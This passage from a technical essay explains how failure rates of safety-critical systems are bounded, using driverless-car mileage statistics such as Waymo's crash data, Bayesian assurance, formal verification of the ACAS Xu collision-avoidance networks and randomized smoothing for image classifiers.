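Littlewood and Strigini call the record extraordinarily impressive, but reply that an argument from 30 years of experience is itself an informal statistical argument. To make it properly, Daniels and Tudor would have to show that most of these systems achieved 10⁻⁹ failures per hour, that the guidelines were the reason, and how likely the next aircraft type is to do the same. The available figures do not establish the first point. A post in the 2015 discussion infers from Boeing's accident statistics that the critical computers of the Airbus A320 and similar aircraft have demonstrated about 10⁻⁸ failures per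 hour. That took hundreds of millions of flight hours with passengers on board, and a new design has no such hours when the regulator must decide whether to certify it.

The objection is weaker still for modest targets. Daniels and Tudor themselves allow that the statistical model may suit a simple interlock that keeps no memory between runs, and a reactor shutdown device is close to that. Demonstrating a rate of one failure in 1,000 hours with 99% confidence takes about 200 days. Bishop (2020) points out in *What do we know about software reliability?* that the British nuclear industry uses statistical testing on its safety-critical systems.

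## Driverless cars: what hundreds of millions of miles establish

Driverless cars have a less strict safety target than airliners. In 2013, crashes in the United States killed 32,719 people, or 1.09 per 100 million miles driven. At an average of 25 miles per hour, that is about 2.7 × 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour, about 270 times the 10⁻⁹ failures per hour that aviation regulators allow for a critical system. A developer that only has to match human drivers can therefore test whether its cars do so by driving a large fleet on the road.

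*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock for the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, contains the best-known calculation of how many test miles are needed to bound the death rate of driverless cars. It treats each mile as a trial that ends with or without a death, so the rule of three applies. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is no higher than 1.09 × 10⁻⁸ deaths per mile, the cars must drive about 275 million miles without a death (3 / (1.09 × 10⁻⁸)). A fleet of 100 test cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance. Google, the leading developer at the time, had 55 cars and had driven about 1.3 million miles since 2009.

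### Why an improvement takes billions of miles

The test requires all 275 million miles to be driven without a death. A fleet exactly as safe as human drivers would average three deaths over that distance. A fleet that is 20% safer would average 2.4 and have only a 9% chance of finishing with none, so the test would fail most such fleets even though they are safer than human drivers.

To show a 20% improvement, the tester has to let deaths happen, count them and compare the count with the human rate. Chance alone typically moves a count of x deaths by about √x, which hides a small difference until the count is large. If H is the human rate and λ the fleet's true rate, Kalra and Paddock's formula for the distance is

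n = λ × ((1.645 + 0.842) / (H − λ))².

The 1.645 sets the confidence at 95%, and the 0.842 gives a fleet that really is safer an 80% chance of passing. Proving a 20% improvement takes 11 billion miles, or about 500 years for the imaginary fleet. Without the 0.842, it takes 5 billion miles, but a safer fleet then passes only half the time. Because the difference between the two rates is squared, smaller improvements take far more miles to prove, and a 5% improvement takes 215 billion.

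Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not establish safety by test-driving their cars before release. That still holds, but the fleets have grown. Waymo (2026) reports that its cars now drive more than 4 million miles a week, nearly ten times the pace of RAND's 100 cars. They drive those miles in a taxi service that is already open to the public.

### Waymo's record so far

In September 2026, Carscoops' *Waymo Says Its Cars Are Involved In 95% Fewer Serious Crashes* reported a new release of Waymo's data, covering 271 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Waymo's data files start in September 2020, according to its release notes (Waymo, 2025), and the latest figures run to the end of June 2026.

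Waymo compares its crash rates with those of human drivers on surface streets in the same areas, and shows its confidence intervals on charts. The intervals in the table come from applying Waymo's method for crash rates, an exact interval for counts of rare events, to the number of crashes implied by its published percentages. These intervals treat the human rate as exactly known.

| Outcome | Human rate per million miles | Waymo crashes | Waymo rate per million miles (95% interval) | Reduction (95% interval) |
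|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.21 | 3 | 0.011 (0.002–0.032) | 95% (85–99%) |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 1.61 | 80 | 0.29 (0.23–0.37) | 82% (77–85%) |
| Any reported injury | 3.77 | 183 | 0.67 (0.58–0.78) | 82% (79–85%) |

Human drivers covering the same distance would have had about 58 crashes with a serious injury or death, 437 with an airbag deployment and 1,024 with an injury. Even at the unfavourable end of each interval, Waymo's cars have fewer than a quarter as many crashes of each kind.

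Common events, such as injuries, gave clear results years before deaths could. Suppose a fleet is 80% safer than human drivers on every outcome, and its owner wants a good chance of showing, with 95% confidence, that it is safer at all. The owner has to allow for two events, and the 95% upper bound on the event rate after two events in n miles is 6.3/n. So the fleet must drive far enough that human drivers would have had 6.3 events. That takes 1.7 million miles for injuries, 3.9 million for airbag deployments, 29 million for serious injuries and 578 million for deaths at the 2013 rate.

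Waymo has generally published results for less severe outcomes first. It published a comparison of injury crashes in 2024, at 7.1 million miles, and added serious injuries to its public figures in June 2025. It still does not report deaths separately, because it has not driven enough miles for a statistically significant result. The trillions of miles Americans drive each year can't make up for this, since nearly all the uncertainty comes from Waymo's much smaller sample.

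Waymo lists a 100% reduction in serious crashes for both Los Angeles and Atlanta, but only the Los Angeles figure is strong evidence of a lower crash rate. Human drivers would have had about ten serious crashes over the same distance in Los Angeles and about two in Atlanta. An average human driver would have a 15% chance of covering the Atlanta miles without one.

### The bound on deaths

At least two fatal crashes have involved a Waymo with nobody at the wheel. In January 2025, another vehicle hit an empty Waymo that had stopped in San Francisco. Humanoid Liability, a website that tracks such incidents, calls it the first fatal crash involving a driverless car with nobody inside. In September 2025, a motorcyclist in Tempe, Arizona, ran into the back of a Waymo that was slowing for a right turn, according to a crash report to NHTSA, the federal road safety regulator. A second car then hit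 the rider and drove away (Boing Boing, 2025).

Waymo publishes no count of fatal crashes, so two is a minimum. The three crashes in the first row of the table above should include every fatal one, which suggests the true number is two or three. But Waymo leaves a crash out of that row until it obtains the police report. The next table gives the one-sided 95% upper confidence bound for each possible count.

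| Fatal crashes in 271 million miles | Upper bound per 100 million miles | Total miles needed to lower the bound to 1.09 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.11 | 275 million |
| 1 | 1.75 | 435 million |
| 2 | 2.32 | 578 million |
| 3 | 2.86 | 711 million |

Waymo would have passed RAND's threshold in the first week of July 2026 if it had had no fatal crashes. It has had two, so its observed rate is 0.74 per 100 million miles. That is below the human rate of 1.09, but the data do not rule out a true rate more than twice the human one. At 4 million miles a week, Waymo would need another year and a half without a fatal crash to rule out a rate above the human one. If its true rate is 0.74, it should expect about two more fatal crashes in that time, so it will probably take longer.

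This comparison is rough because the two rates count different things. When two human-driven cars collide and one person dies, the national rate counts one death over the miles driven by both cars. When one of the cars is a Waymo, Waymo's rate counts the crash over Waymo's miles alone. The average police-reported crash in 2022 involved 1.8 vehicles, so a fair human figure for involvement in fatal crashes could be well above 1.09. On the other hand, the national rate includes motorcyclists, who die about 20 times as often per mile, and roads that Waymo's figures leave out.

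The distinction between injuries and deaths partly settles a public dispute. *We Still Don't Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers* (Zipper, January 2026) argued that the question was still open. A blog post, *We Absolutely Do Know That Waymos Are Safer Than Human Drivers* (2026), replied that their risk of a serious crash was 80% to 90% lower than that of human drivers. The reply is right about serious crashes unless the human benchmark is badly wrong, but Zipper is still right that we don't know whether robotaxis are safer when only deaths are counted.

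### Which human drivers, and on which roads

In July 2026, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by American insurers, published an independent study, *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people*. It compares about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024 with some 222 billion human-driven miles in the same cities and years. Waymo's crash rate was 68% lower overall, 76% lower in Phoenix, 71% lower in Los Angeles and 35% lower in San Francisco. It was 4% higher in Austin, but there were too few miles there for a firm conclusion.

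The 68% covers crashes of every severity, including minor ones, which are the hardest to compare. About half of all crashes by human drivers go unreported, as do a third of those with injuries. Until 2025, driverless car companies had to report even a car scraping its underside on the way into a car park. IIHS had to clean up the company reports before it could compare them with human crashes. Its analysis was independent, but it relied on crash reports and mileage from Waymo.

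Waymo assumes that police never hear of 32% of human drivers' injury crashes, and raises the human rate to account for them. Without that adjustment, the human rate would fall from 3.77 to about 2.56 per million miles, and Waymo's advantage from 82% to 74%. Waymo also weights the human rate towards the districts where its cars drive most. The human injury rate it uses for San Francisco is more than three times the one for Phoenix, so location makes a large difference. The human rate would have to be more than five times too high for Waymo to have no advantage on injuries.

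A harder objection is that the human average includes people who are drunk, exhausted or driving an old car. Waymo replies that it wants to measure its effect on the roads as they are. A study with the reinsurer Swiss Re, covering 25 million miles, offers some evidence about old cars. It found 92% fewer injury claims against Waymo than against human drivers in general, and 90% fewer than against drivers of recent models. Nobody has reliable figures on how many miles drunk drivers cover. According to Kalra and Paddock, 41% of fatal crashes involve alcohol. If those crashes were excluded from the human rate and the miles stayed the same, the target would fall to 0.64 deaths per 100 million miles, and a fleet would need to drive 466 million miles without a death to show that it meets the target.

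The comparison also covers a limited set of roads. Analysts cited by Quartz (2026) point out that Waymo's cars drive only on city roads it has mapped in advance. Waymo leaves motorways out of its published comparison, and none of its five cities gets much snow. The comparison can't yet adjust for the time of day, although crash rates are generally higher late at night. The result can still be right, but only for one operational profile. In Phoenix, Waymo's cars have 71% fewer injury crashes than human drivers, but miles driven there cannot rule out that the cars would do much worse in a Minneapolis winter.

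*Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a safety researcher's post on a mailing list for system safety engineers, warns against relying on the net failure rate at all. A low average can hide a transfer of risk from one group of road users to another, or negligent driving that has not yet hurt anyone. Waymo's figures show no such transfer among the groups they cover, with injury crashes down 93% for pedestrians, 86% for cyclists and 82% for motorcyclists. But the company had to recall its software in December 2025 because its cars kept illegally passing stopped school buses. Driving like this can go on for months without changing the injury count.

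### Crashes that another driver caused

Waymo counts every crash that involves one of its moving cars, whoever caused it. This includes crashes in which another driver hits the car from behind, which the car can do little to prevent. Of Waymo's 183 injury crashes, 88 were rear-end collisions, only 48% fewer than expected of human drivers. At intersections, it had 15 injury crashes against an expected 404, which is 96% fewer.

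Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* reviews 78 crashes from August 2025 to March 2026 that caused an injury or set off an airbag. Many involved serious mistakes by other drivers. In one, a pickup truck went out of control, broke through a steel railing and fell more than 15 feet onto the road below.

Counting every crash, whoever caused it, for both Waymo and human drivers avoids disputes over blame and fits the public's concern, which is whether a crash happens. In both known fatal crashes, another vehicle hit the Waymo, so a count of only the fatal crashes that Waymo caused might be zero, with an upper bound of 1.11. But the human benchmark would then also have to exclude crashes that human drivers didn't cause. If human drivers are blameless in half of the fatal crashes they are involved in, their rate halves, and the distance needed to match it doubles to 550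 million miles. Blame is also a poor guide to safety, because a car that stops unexpectedly in traffic may cause a collision for which the driver behind is legally at fault.

### Software that changes during the count

A bound on a failure rate strictly applies only to the version that produced the data, but Waymo combines miles from every version since 2020. It argues that researchers have long grouped several manufacturers together when studying technologies such as automatic emergency braking, and that splitting the miles by version would leave too few in each group. Combining them is reasonable for estimating how the whole programme has affected road safety. To assess the safety of a new version, Waymo relies on a review before each release rather than on the crash record.

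Suppose a version stays in use for eight weeks and drives 32 million miles. Even with no deaths, the upper bound on its death rate would still be 9.4 per 100 million miles, almost nine times the human rate. Injury crashes are more common, and at Waymo's average rate the version should have about 22 of them. Eight weeks would therefore probably be enough to detect an update that doubled the injury crash rate, but not one that only introduced a rare but deadly fault.

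*Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (Zhao, Robu and colleagues, 2020) discusses the same difficulty with road-testing data and considers one argument for combining data from different software versions. If a simple safety system can always bring the car to a stop, and engineers do not change it, the car's overall failure rate might stay roughly constant while the rest of the software evolves. The paper describes this as only a first approximation, because new driving software also introduces new errors that the safety system has to catch.

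Zhao and colleagues also fitted reliability growth models to 528 occasions when a Waymo handed control to its human driver during 51 months of testing in California. After correction for past errors, most of the models gave a typical distance of 7,000 to 8,000 miles to the next handover. Such forecasts help a company plan its tests, but they warn against using the models for safety claims, because the latest update might have made the car much worse and the forecast would not change until the next failure.

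### Starting from a partial belief

Engineers usually know something about a car before it goes on the road, perhaps from simulations or from checking its emergency stop system. Bayesian statistics can combine this knowledge with test results. The assessor assigns a prior probability to every possible failure rate, then updates these probabilities with the results. But nobody can justify a complete set of prior probabilities for rates near 10⁻⁸. When tests produce few or no failures, the probabilities that the assessor made up can determine the answer.

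Conservative Bayesian inference requires the assessor to state only the part of the prior that they can defend. In Zhao and colleagues' example, the engineers aimed for a rate of fatal events one hundredth of the human rate, so their goal is ε = 1.09 × 10⁻¹⁰ per mile. The assessor is 90% confident that the engineers met this goal (θ = 0.9) and has no view on how bad the car is if they did not. The assessor wants to show that the car is at least as safe as human drivers, with a rate no higher than p = 1.09 × 10⁻⁸ per mile.

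Many priors fit this belief, and the method uses the one that leaves the least confidence in the claim after the tests. For a record without deaths, that prior puts all its weight on two rates. It puts 90% on ε, because a lower rate would make a clean record more likely and so raise confidence in the claim. It puts the other 10% just above p, because a rate of p or less would make the claim true, and clean miles would make a higher rate unlikely faster.

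Bayes' theorem then gives the confidence in the claim after n miles without a death:

confidence = θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ].

Setting this to 95% and solving for the distance gives

n ≈ ln(19 × (1 − θ) / θ) / (p − ε).

With θ = 0.9, the answer is 69 million miles, a quarter of RAND's figure. With θ = 0.1, it is 476 million. The two methods agree when the assessor starts at about 49%, although the confidence they produce does not mean the same thing. The saving at θ = 0.9 comes entirely from the assessor's initial 90% confidence, and Zhao and colleagues admit that nobody has solved the problem of justifying prior beliefs strong enough for the safety levels people want from cars. The method also cannot support a claim stricter than ε, however many failure-free miles the cars drive, because the assessor stated no prior belief that the rate might be lower.

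A death changes the result sharply. Claiming a rate below 4.12 × 10⁻⁹ after one fatality takes about 1.15 billion miles with the exact method and 3.88 billion with the conservative prior at θ = 0.9. The worst prior now puts the 90% on the lowest rate the assessor considers possible, which Zhao and colleagues set at 10⁻¹⁵ per mile. A death is almost impossible at that rate, so it counts heavily against the belief that the engineers met their goal.

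The result therefore depends heavily on the floor of 10⁻¹⁵, which nobody can measure. Raising it to 10⁻¹² would reduce the 3.88 billion miles to 2.2 billion. With the original floor and two fatal crashes, an assessor would need about 3 billion miles to claim that a car matches the human rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles. That is eleven times the distance Waymo has driven and five times what the exact method requires, so a strong prior belief reduces the driving needed only as long as there are no fatal crashes.

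#### When miles are not independent

Both calculations assume that each mile is an independent trial. This is doubtful in a fleet, since every car may run the same software and rely on the same maps. Suppose crashes come in groups of three on average, perhaps because a faulty map causes several cars to crash before the company withdraws it. The same number of crashes then comes from only a third as many separate events, so an unsafe fleet's probability of having a clean record rises from (1 − p)ⁿ to (1 − p)ⁿᐟ³. The distance needed triples, from 275 million miles to 825 million for RAND's calculation and from 69 million to 208 million for the assessor with θ = 0.9.

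Miles may be the wrong thing to count for a fault that would affect the whole fleet at once. A company that sent its cars a new map every month from September 2020 to June 2026 would have sent 70 maps. If none caused a disaster, the upper bound on the chance that the next one will is about 4%, however far the cars drove.

### Why chosen scenarios do not give a rate

Developers also test cars in chosen situations, such as a child running out from behind a parked van, in simulation or on a closed track. This scenario-based testing is much faster than waiting for the situation to arise on the road. Waymo, for example, reconstructed fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and put its software in the place of each driver in turn. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, and 82% of crashes when it replaced the other driver.

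To turn such results into a failure rate, a developer also has to know how often each situation occurs:

failures per mile = sum over all scenarios of (encounters per mile × chance of failure per encounter).

Scenario tests measure only the chance of failure per encounter. If a car meets the running child once in 100,000 miles and fails to stop once in a thousand times, that adds one failure per 100 million miles, which is close to the rate of deaths from human driving. If it also fails every time it meets a lorry carrying a mirror, but meets one only once in 10 billion miles, that adds a hundredth of a failure per 100 million miles. A test team would find the mirror fault on the first try but might need a thousand tries to find the other. Repairing the mirror fault would shorten the list of known bugs but hardly change the failure rate.

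The number of bugs a team finds is a poor measure of how often its car will fail. A team that finds 50 failing scenarios may have a worse car than a team that finds five, or it may have looked harder. Importance sampling can correct for deliberately choosing difficult cases, but only if the tester knows how likely each case was to be chosen and how likely it is to occur in real use.

The sum omits scenarios that nobody thought of. Reconstructions of human crashes are especially limited in this way because they contain only the mistakes that people make. A set of crashes between human drivers would not have shown Waymo that its cars would pass stopped school buses. Kalra and Paddock still recommend simulation and scenario tests as a supplement to driving, since evidence from road miles alone comes too late to inform a release. Good results in these tests are a reason to believe that a car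 is safe, but an assessor who uses them in a conservative Bayesian calculation still has to explain why they justify 90% confidence and not 50%.

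## A collision-avoidance neural network: proof, and proof combined with sampling

A test fleet can drive for years without meeting a particular situation that its software handles badly. For a small enough neural network, engineers can prove that a failure never occurs in a region of inputs, including inputs that nobody will test. A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on parameters, which are numbers that training has adjusted. Programmers don't write its rules, so reading the code reveals little about what it will do.

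The standard test case for such proofs is ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. It advises an aircraft whether to turn when another one, the intruder, comes near. Katz, Barrett and colleagues explain in *Reluplex* (2017) that the designers first kept the advice in a lookup table of more than 2 gigabytes, which raised doubts about whether certified aircraft computers had enough memory. To replace the table, researchers then trained 45 small prototype networks that together take up less than 3 megabytes.

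Each network has 300 neurons, the simple units that do its arithmetic. It receives five numbers: the distance to the intruder, the intruder's direction, the intruder's heading relative to the aircraft's own, and the speeds of both aircraft. It returns five scores, one for "clear of conflict" (no need to turn) and four for weak and strong turns to the left and right. The system gives the advice with the lowest score. It chooses among the 45 networks based on the previous advice and how soon the two aircraft will lose their vertical separation.

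Earlier certification work on the system included 1.5 million simulated encounters. If none of them ended in failure, the rule of three would bound the failure rate at 2 × 10⁻⁶ per encounter, provided the simulator matched real traffic. The networks could still give dangerous advice at points between the tested ones.

### One property, proved for every input in a region

Katz and colleagues wrote down ten properties that the networks should have. The third concerns an intruder that is straight ahead and flying towards the aircraft. In that situation the network must not answer "clear of conflict". To put this in symbols, let ρ be the distance in feet, θ the intruder's direction and ψ its relative heading in radians, v_own and v_int the two speeds in feet per second, and y the scores. For every input with

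1500 ≤ ρ ≤ 1800, −0.06 ≤ θ ≤ 0.06, ψ ≥ 3.10, v_own ≥ 980 and v_int ≥ 960,

the network must satisfy

y_clear > min(y_weak left, y_weak right, y_strong left, y_strong right).

The angle limits put the intruder within about 3.4 degrees of straight ahead and within about 2.4 degrees of a head-on course. These conditions describe a five-dimensional box with far too many points to test one by one. A solver instead searches the box for a counterexample, an input for which "clear of conflict" has the lowest score, and proves the property by showing that none exists.

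The search is possible because each neuron follows a simple rule. It takes a weighted sum of the values in the previous layer. If the sum is positive, the neuron is "on" and outputs the sum; otherwise it is "off" and outputs zero. Once the solver has fixed every neuron as on or off, the network reduces to a linear formula, and linear programming, a standard method, can determine whether a counterexample exists with that pattern. But 300 neurons have 2³⁰⁰ on-off patterns, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰, so the solver can't check them all.

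A toy network shows how the solver avoids most case splits. The network has one input x between −1 and 1, two neurons a = max(0, x) and b = max(0, −x), and the output y = a + b. The claim is that y never exceeds 1. Bounding each neuron separately gives only y ≤ 2, because a and b can each reach 1. The solver therefore splits a into two cases. If a is on, x is at least 0, so b is off and y = x ≤ 1. If a is off, x is at most 0, so b = −x and y = −x ≤ 1. The two cases cover every input, so the claim holds. The solver didn't need to split b as well, because each case for a also determined b.

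Reluplex, the solver that Katz and colleagues built, delays splitting. It allows a mismatch between a neuron's input and output, repairs it, and splits the neuron only after five repairs. Splitting about 10% of the neurons was often enough to fix all the others. Proving the third property for 42 of the networks took 52,080 splits and a little under eight hours in total. Katz and colleagues left out three networks for situations in which the previous advice was "clear of conflict" and the aircraft would keep their vertical separation for at least another minute.

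#### Why no solver is fast on every network

Katz and colleagues also proved that the search for a counterexample is NP-complete. Checking a proposed counterexample is easy, since it takes one run of the network, but finding one can be as hard as solving 3-SAT. In that problem, one has to decide whether some choice of true and false for a set of variables satisfies a list of clauses with three terms each. Write 1 for true and 0 for false. A single neuron is then enough to evaluate a clause with terms q₁, q₂ and q₃:

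clause value = 1 − max(0, 1 − (q₁ + q₂ + q₃)).

A clause's value is 1 if at least one of its terms is true and 0 otherwise. The values of n clauses add up to n only if every clause holds, so checking whether the network's output can reach n amounts to checking whether the 3-SAT problem has a solution. Two more neurons per variable keep the inputs close to 0 or 1.

A method that settled every query in time polynomial in the network's size would therefore also solve 3-SAT and every other NP-complete problem in polynomial time, and nobody has found such a method. This hardness result concerns the worst case, so the networks people want to verify may be easier.

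### How large a network current verifiers handle

Verifiers have become much faster since 2017. Reluplex spent more than four days proving the first ACAS Xu property for 41 networks and ran out of time on the other four. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026) reports that three of the 13 competing tools settled all 186 ACAS Xu queries within a limit of 116 seconds per query, proving 139 and finding counterexamples to 47. The best tools now use graphics processors to bound every neuron's value over a whole region of inputs at once, and split the problem into cases only where the bounds are too loose.

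Most of the larger networks in the competition classify images. Nobody can write a formula for which pixels make up a cat, so the queries concern robustness. The verifier has to prove that no small change to a particular picture alters its classification. The table shows how the overall winner, α,β-CROWN, did on some of the benchmarks.

| Network | Parameters | Proved | Refuted | Unsettled or wrong |
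|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| VGGNet-16, photographs | 138 million | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| TinyImageNet classifier, small photographs | 3.6 million | 139 | 38 | 23 |
| Vision transformers, small photographs | 68,000–76,000 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Traffic sign classifiers | 0.9–1.8 million | 0 | 36 | 9 |

A network's parameter count is a poor predictor of how hard it is to verify. VGGNet-16 has about 10,000 times as many parameters as an ACAS Xu network, but its 18 queries concern changes to individual photographs, in some cases to a single pixel. If the region of allowed inputs is small enough, most neurons stay either on or off throughout it and don't have to be split into cases. The vision transformers are tiny but contain operations that do not become linear when a neuron is fixed on or off. Their proposers also removed the easy queries, so the 62% success rate understates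 how well the tools would do on an average picture.

Language models are also transformers, but with far more parameters. The benchmark closest to a language model is safeNLP, whose networks have about 4,000 parameters. These networks sort sentences into two classes after a separate language model has turned each sentence into a list of numbers. A proof about such a classifier does not extend to the language model that produced the numbers.

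### What the proof leaves open

A proof is only as useful as the property it establishes. Katz and colleagues' second property required that "clear of conflict" never get the worst score when the intruder is distant and much slower. It failed on 35 of the 36 networks they tried, but they report that the behaviour was acceptable because the networks strongly favour repeating their previous advice, so the mistake was in the property. By contrast, a counterexample to the eighth property revealed a real discrepancy with the lookup table, which the developers planned to fix by retraining.

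Even a sensible property may be weak evidence of safety. Two aircraft that meet the conditions of the third property are at most 1,800 feet apart and closing at about 1,940 feet per second or more. If they are at the same height, they are less than a second from collision. A strong turn of 3 degrees per second would move an aircraft only about 22 feet sideways in that time. The property is a good check for gross errors, but the aircraft's survival depends on the advice it got much earlier.

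The proof also does not apply outside its box. The box for the third property takes up about one part in 40 million of the volume of the full input range that Katz and colleagues give for the networks. We can't infer from this what share of real encounters the proof covers, because volume doesn't measure how often inputs occur in use. The other nine properties cover different regions, some much larger, but each rules out only particular kinds of bad advice.

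The proof also does not cover the rest of the aircraft. A faulty sensor can give the network the wrong distance, the software can select the wrong network from the 45, and the aircraft can fail to carry out the turn. Each property concerns a single piece of advice. To show that following the advice prevents a collision, engineers would have to verify a sequence of advice together with the motion of both aircraft. Katz and colleagues left this for future work.

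Verifiers can have bugs too. Eight of the 13 tools in the competition gave at least one answer that the organisers marked as wrong or as lacking a valid counterexample. α,β-CROWN had one such answer and NeuralSAT, which finished fourth, had 94. Vibecheck, which two researchers at Stony Brook University built in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code, had none and finished second.

A false proof is detected only if someone finds a counterexample or already knows the right answer. The tool ACT reported proofs for all 200 vision transformer queries, 77 more than the overall winner, and received full marks because nobody refuted them. But ACT gave ten wrong answers elsewhere. The vision transformer benchmark's proposers had also removed most pictures with known counterexamples, and they warn that it may therefore not expose a faulty verifier. Another benchmark tests the tools by encoding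 3-SAT problems with known answers as networks, as in the NP-completeness argument. The organisers eventually want every verifier to produce a proof that can be checked separately.

#### A verified network that failed through rounding

Katz and colleagues acknowledge that verifiers usually reason about exact numbers, while computers round the result of each calculation to a fixed number of digits. Reluplex also ran on rounded numbers, so they measured the accumulated error every 5,000 steps and rebuilt the equations if it exceeded 10⁻⁶. They say this raises confidence in the answers but does not guarantee that they are correct.

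Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, produced actual failures in networks that they had trained to recognise handwritten digits and small photographs and checked with a verifier called MIPVerify. They darkened a picture until MIPVerify could only just prove that no permitted change would alter the network's answer. They then used the verifier to find the permitted picture that came closest to altering the answer, and adjusted it in random steps of at most two ten-millionths of the brightness range. Eventually the running network misclassified a permitted picture, an error that MIPVerify's proof had ruled out. They found such pictures for each of five ways of running the network in PyTorch, a widely used software library. Each way rounds differently, so each needed its own search.

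They had to darken the original pictures first, which one could object to, but *Getting a-Round Guarantees* (2022) reports failures for unaltered test pictures, within the range of changes that the verifier had certified as harmless.

Failures of this kind occur only where two scores are almost equal, so ordinary use would rarely produce one. But an attacker can search for them, and Jia and Rinard conclude that a verifier that ignores rounding offers no guarantee against malicious inputs. One remedy is interval arithmetic, which replaces each number with lower and upper limits that are certain to enclose the exact result. PyRAT, one of the three tools that settled every ACAS Xu query, accounts for rounding when it runs on an ordinary processor. The competition still has to allow for some ambiguity, so if a counterexample breaks the property only within a tolerance of 10⁻⁴ on the outputs,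 the organisers give it full points but do not use it to penalise a tool that claimed a proof.

### Randomized smoothing: a guarantee obtained by sampling

In 2019, no exact verifier could handle a network large enough for ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) avoided the problem by treating the network as a black box. The method adds random noise to the picture many times, runs the network on each noisy copy, and takes the most common answer. If the network gives one answer often enough, a theorem guarantees that the most common answer stays the same for every sufficiently small change to the picture.

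The noise follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, independently for every pixel value. Let p_A be the probability that the network gives the most common answer on a noisy copy, and p_B the probability of the runner-up. The answer cannot change as long as the altered picture is within a distance

R = (σ / 2) × (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

of the original. Here Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations, so that Φ⁻¹(0.5) = 0 and Φ⁻¹(0.99) ≈ 2.33. The distance is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all pixel values, on a scale where each value runs from 0 to 1. Since p_B can be at most 1 − p_A, a tester who knows only p_A can use the simpler formula R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p_A). With σ = 0.25 and p_A = 0.99, the radius is 0.58.

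The formula comes from considering an attacker who shifts the picture by a distance d, which moves the cloud of noisy copies with it. In the worst case, a flat boundary perpendicular to the shift separates the original answer from a different one. The probability of the original answer then falls from p_A to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − d/σ), which stays above one half as long as d is less than σ × Φ⁻¹(p_A). Cohen and colleagues proved that no larger radius can be guaranteed without knowing more about the network.

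#### How the number of samples caps the radius

Nobody can calculate p_A exactly for a large network, so the tester estimates it from samples. Even if all n noisy copies get the same answer, p_A could be slightly below 1. The calculation is the same as for the rule of three, with 0.001 in place of 0.05 for 99.9% confidence:

p_A ≥ 0.001^(1/n) ≈ 1 − 6.9/n.

If all 100,000 samples agree, the lower bound on p_A is 0.99993, and Φ⁻¹(0.99993) is about 3.8. The certified radius can therefore be at most about 3.8σ, however robust the network is. The limit would be 2.5σ with a thousand samples and 4.3σ with a million. Doubling it from 3.8σ to 7.6σ would take about 5 × 10¹⁴ samples, because the tails of the normal distribution are thin.

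A tester can also enlarge the radius by adding more noise, but the noise hides details the network needs. In Cohen and colleagues' results, raising σ from 0.25 to 1.00 cut ordinary accuracy on ImageNet from 67% to 44%.

The resulting guarantee combines a deterministic claim with a probabilistic one. It covers every change within the radius, including those an attacker chooses, but the radius is estimated from a sample. At 99.9% confidence, up to one certificate in a thousand could have too large a radius. The guarantee also applies to the most common answer over all possible noise, which the system in use can only estimate from a limited number of noisy copies.

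Certified accuracy is the share of test pictures that a system classifies correctly with a guarantee at the stated size of change. The table compares the original smoothing results with the 2026 competition's figures for networks trained to be provably robust. The 2026 figures come from proofs by α,β-CROWN, which was allowed up to 1,000 seconds per picture. CIFAR-10 contains small pictures in ten classes, and TinyImageNet contains slightly larger ones in 200.

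| Method | Pictures | Permitted change | Ordinary accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smoothing, 2019 | ImageNet | Total distance 0.5 | 67% | 49% |
| Smoothing, 2019 | ImageNet | Total distance 1.0 | 57% | 37% |
| Smoothing, 2019 | ImageNet | Total distance 3.0 | 44% | 12% |
| Proof, 2026 | CIFAR-10 | 2/255 per pixel value | 84% | 66% |
| Proof, 2026 | CIFAR-10 | 8/255 per pixel value | 57% | 35% |
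| Proof, 2026 | TinyImageNet | 1/255 per pixel value | 42% | 28% |

The methods can't be ranked from these two sets of figures, because both the pictures and the permitted changes differ. In both sets, the guarantees cover only very small changes and still fail for a large share of pictures. A total distance of 0.5 allows an attacker to change one pixel value by half its range, or to change each of the roughly 150,000 values in an ImageNet picture by a third of one brightness level out of 255. Rotating the picture or putting a sticker on the object would usually change the picture by far more.

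### Proving some regions and sampling the rest

Proof and sampling can also divide the inputs between them. Ray and Thakkar prove that some regions contain no failures and test only in the others. Let w be the share of real use that falls outside the proved regions, and p the failure rate there. The proved regions contribute no failures, so the overall failure rate is w × p. If n tests drawn from the unproved part all succeed, the rule of three gives p ≤ 3/n, and therefore

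overall failure rate ≤ 3w / n, with 95% confidence.

Suppose a proof covers 99% of use, and 3,000 tests of the remaining 1% produce no failure. The failure rate within that 1% is at most 10⁻³, so the overall rate is at most 10⁻² × 10⁻³ = 10⁻⁵. Without the proof, the same bound would take 300,000 tests drawn from all real use, and about 297,000 of them would fall on inputs that the proof covers. For a target of 10⁻⁹, Ray and Thakkar calculate that the number of tests falls from three billion to three million if 0.1% of use remains unproved, and to 3,000 if one use in a million does. These figures all treat the proof as certain, so any doubt about its assumptions has to be added to the bound.

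Their tool, DiSE, decides where to prove and where to test as it runs. It starts with all inputs in one region, runs the program on a small sample, and records which branches the program takes. It then uses a solver to check whether every input in the region leads to the same branches and outcome. If so, the region needs no more tests. If not, DiSE either splits the region at one of the program's conditions or runs more tests inside it, depending on which is expected to reduce uncertainty more for the computation it takes.

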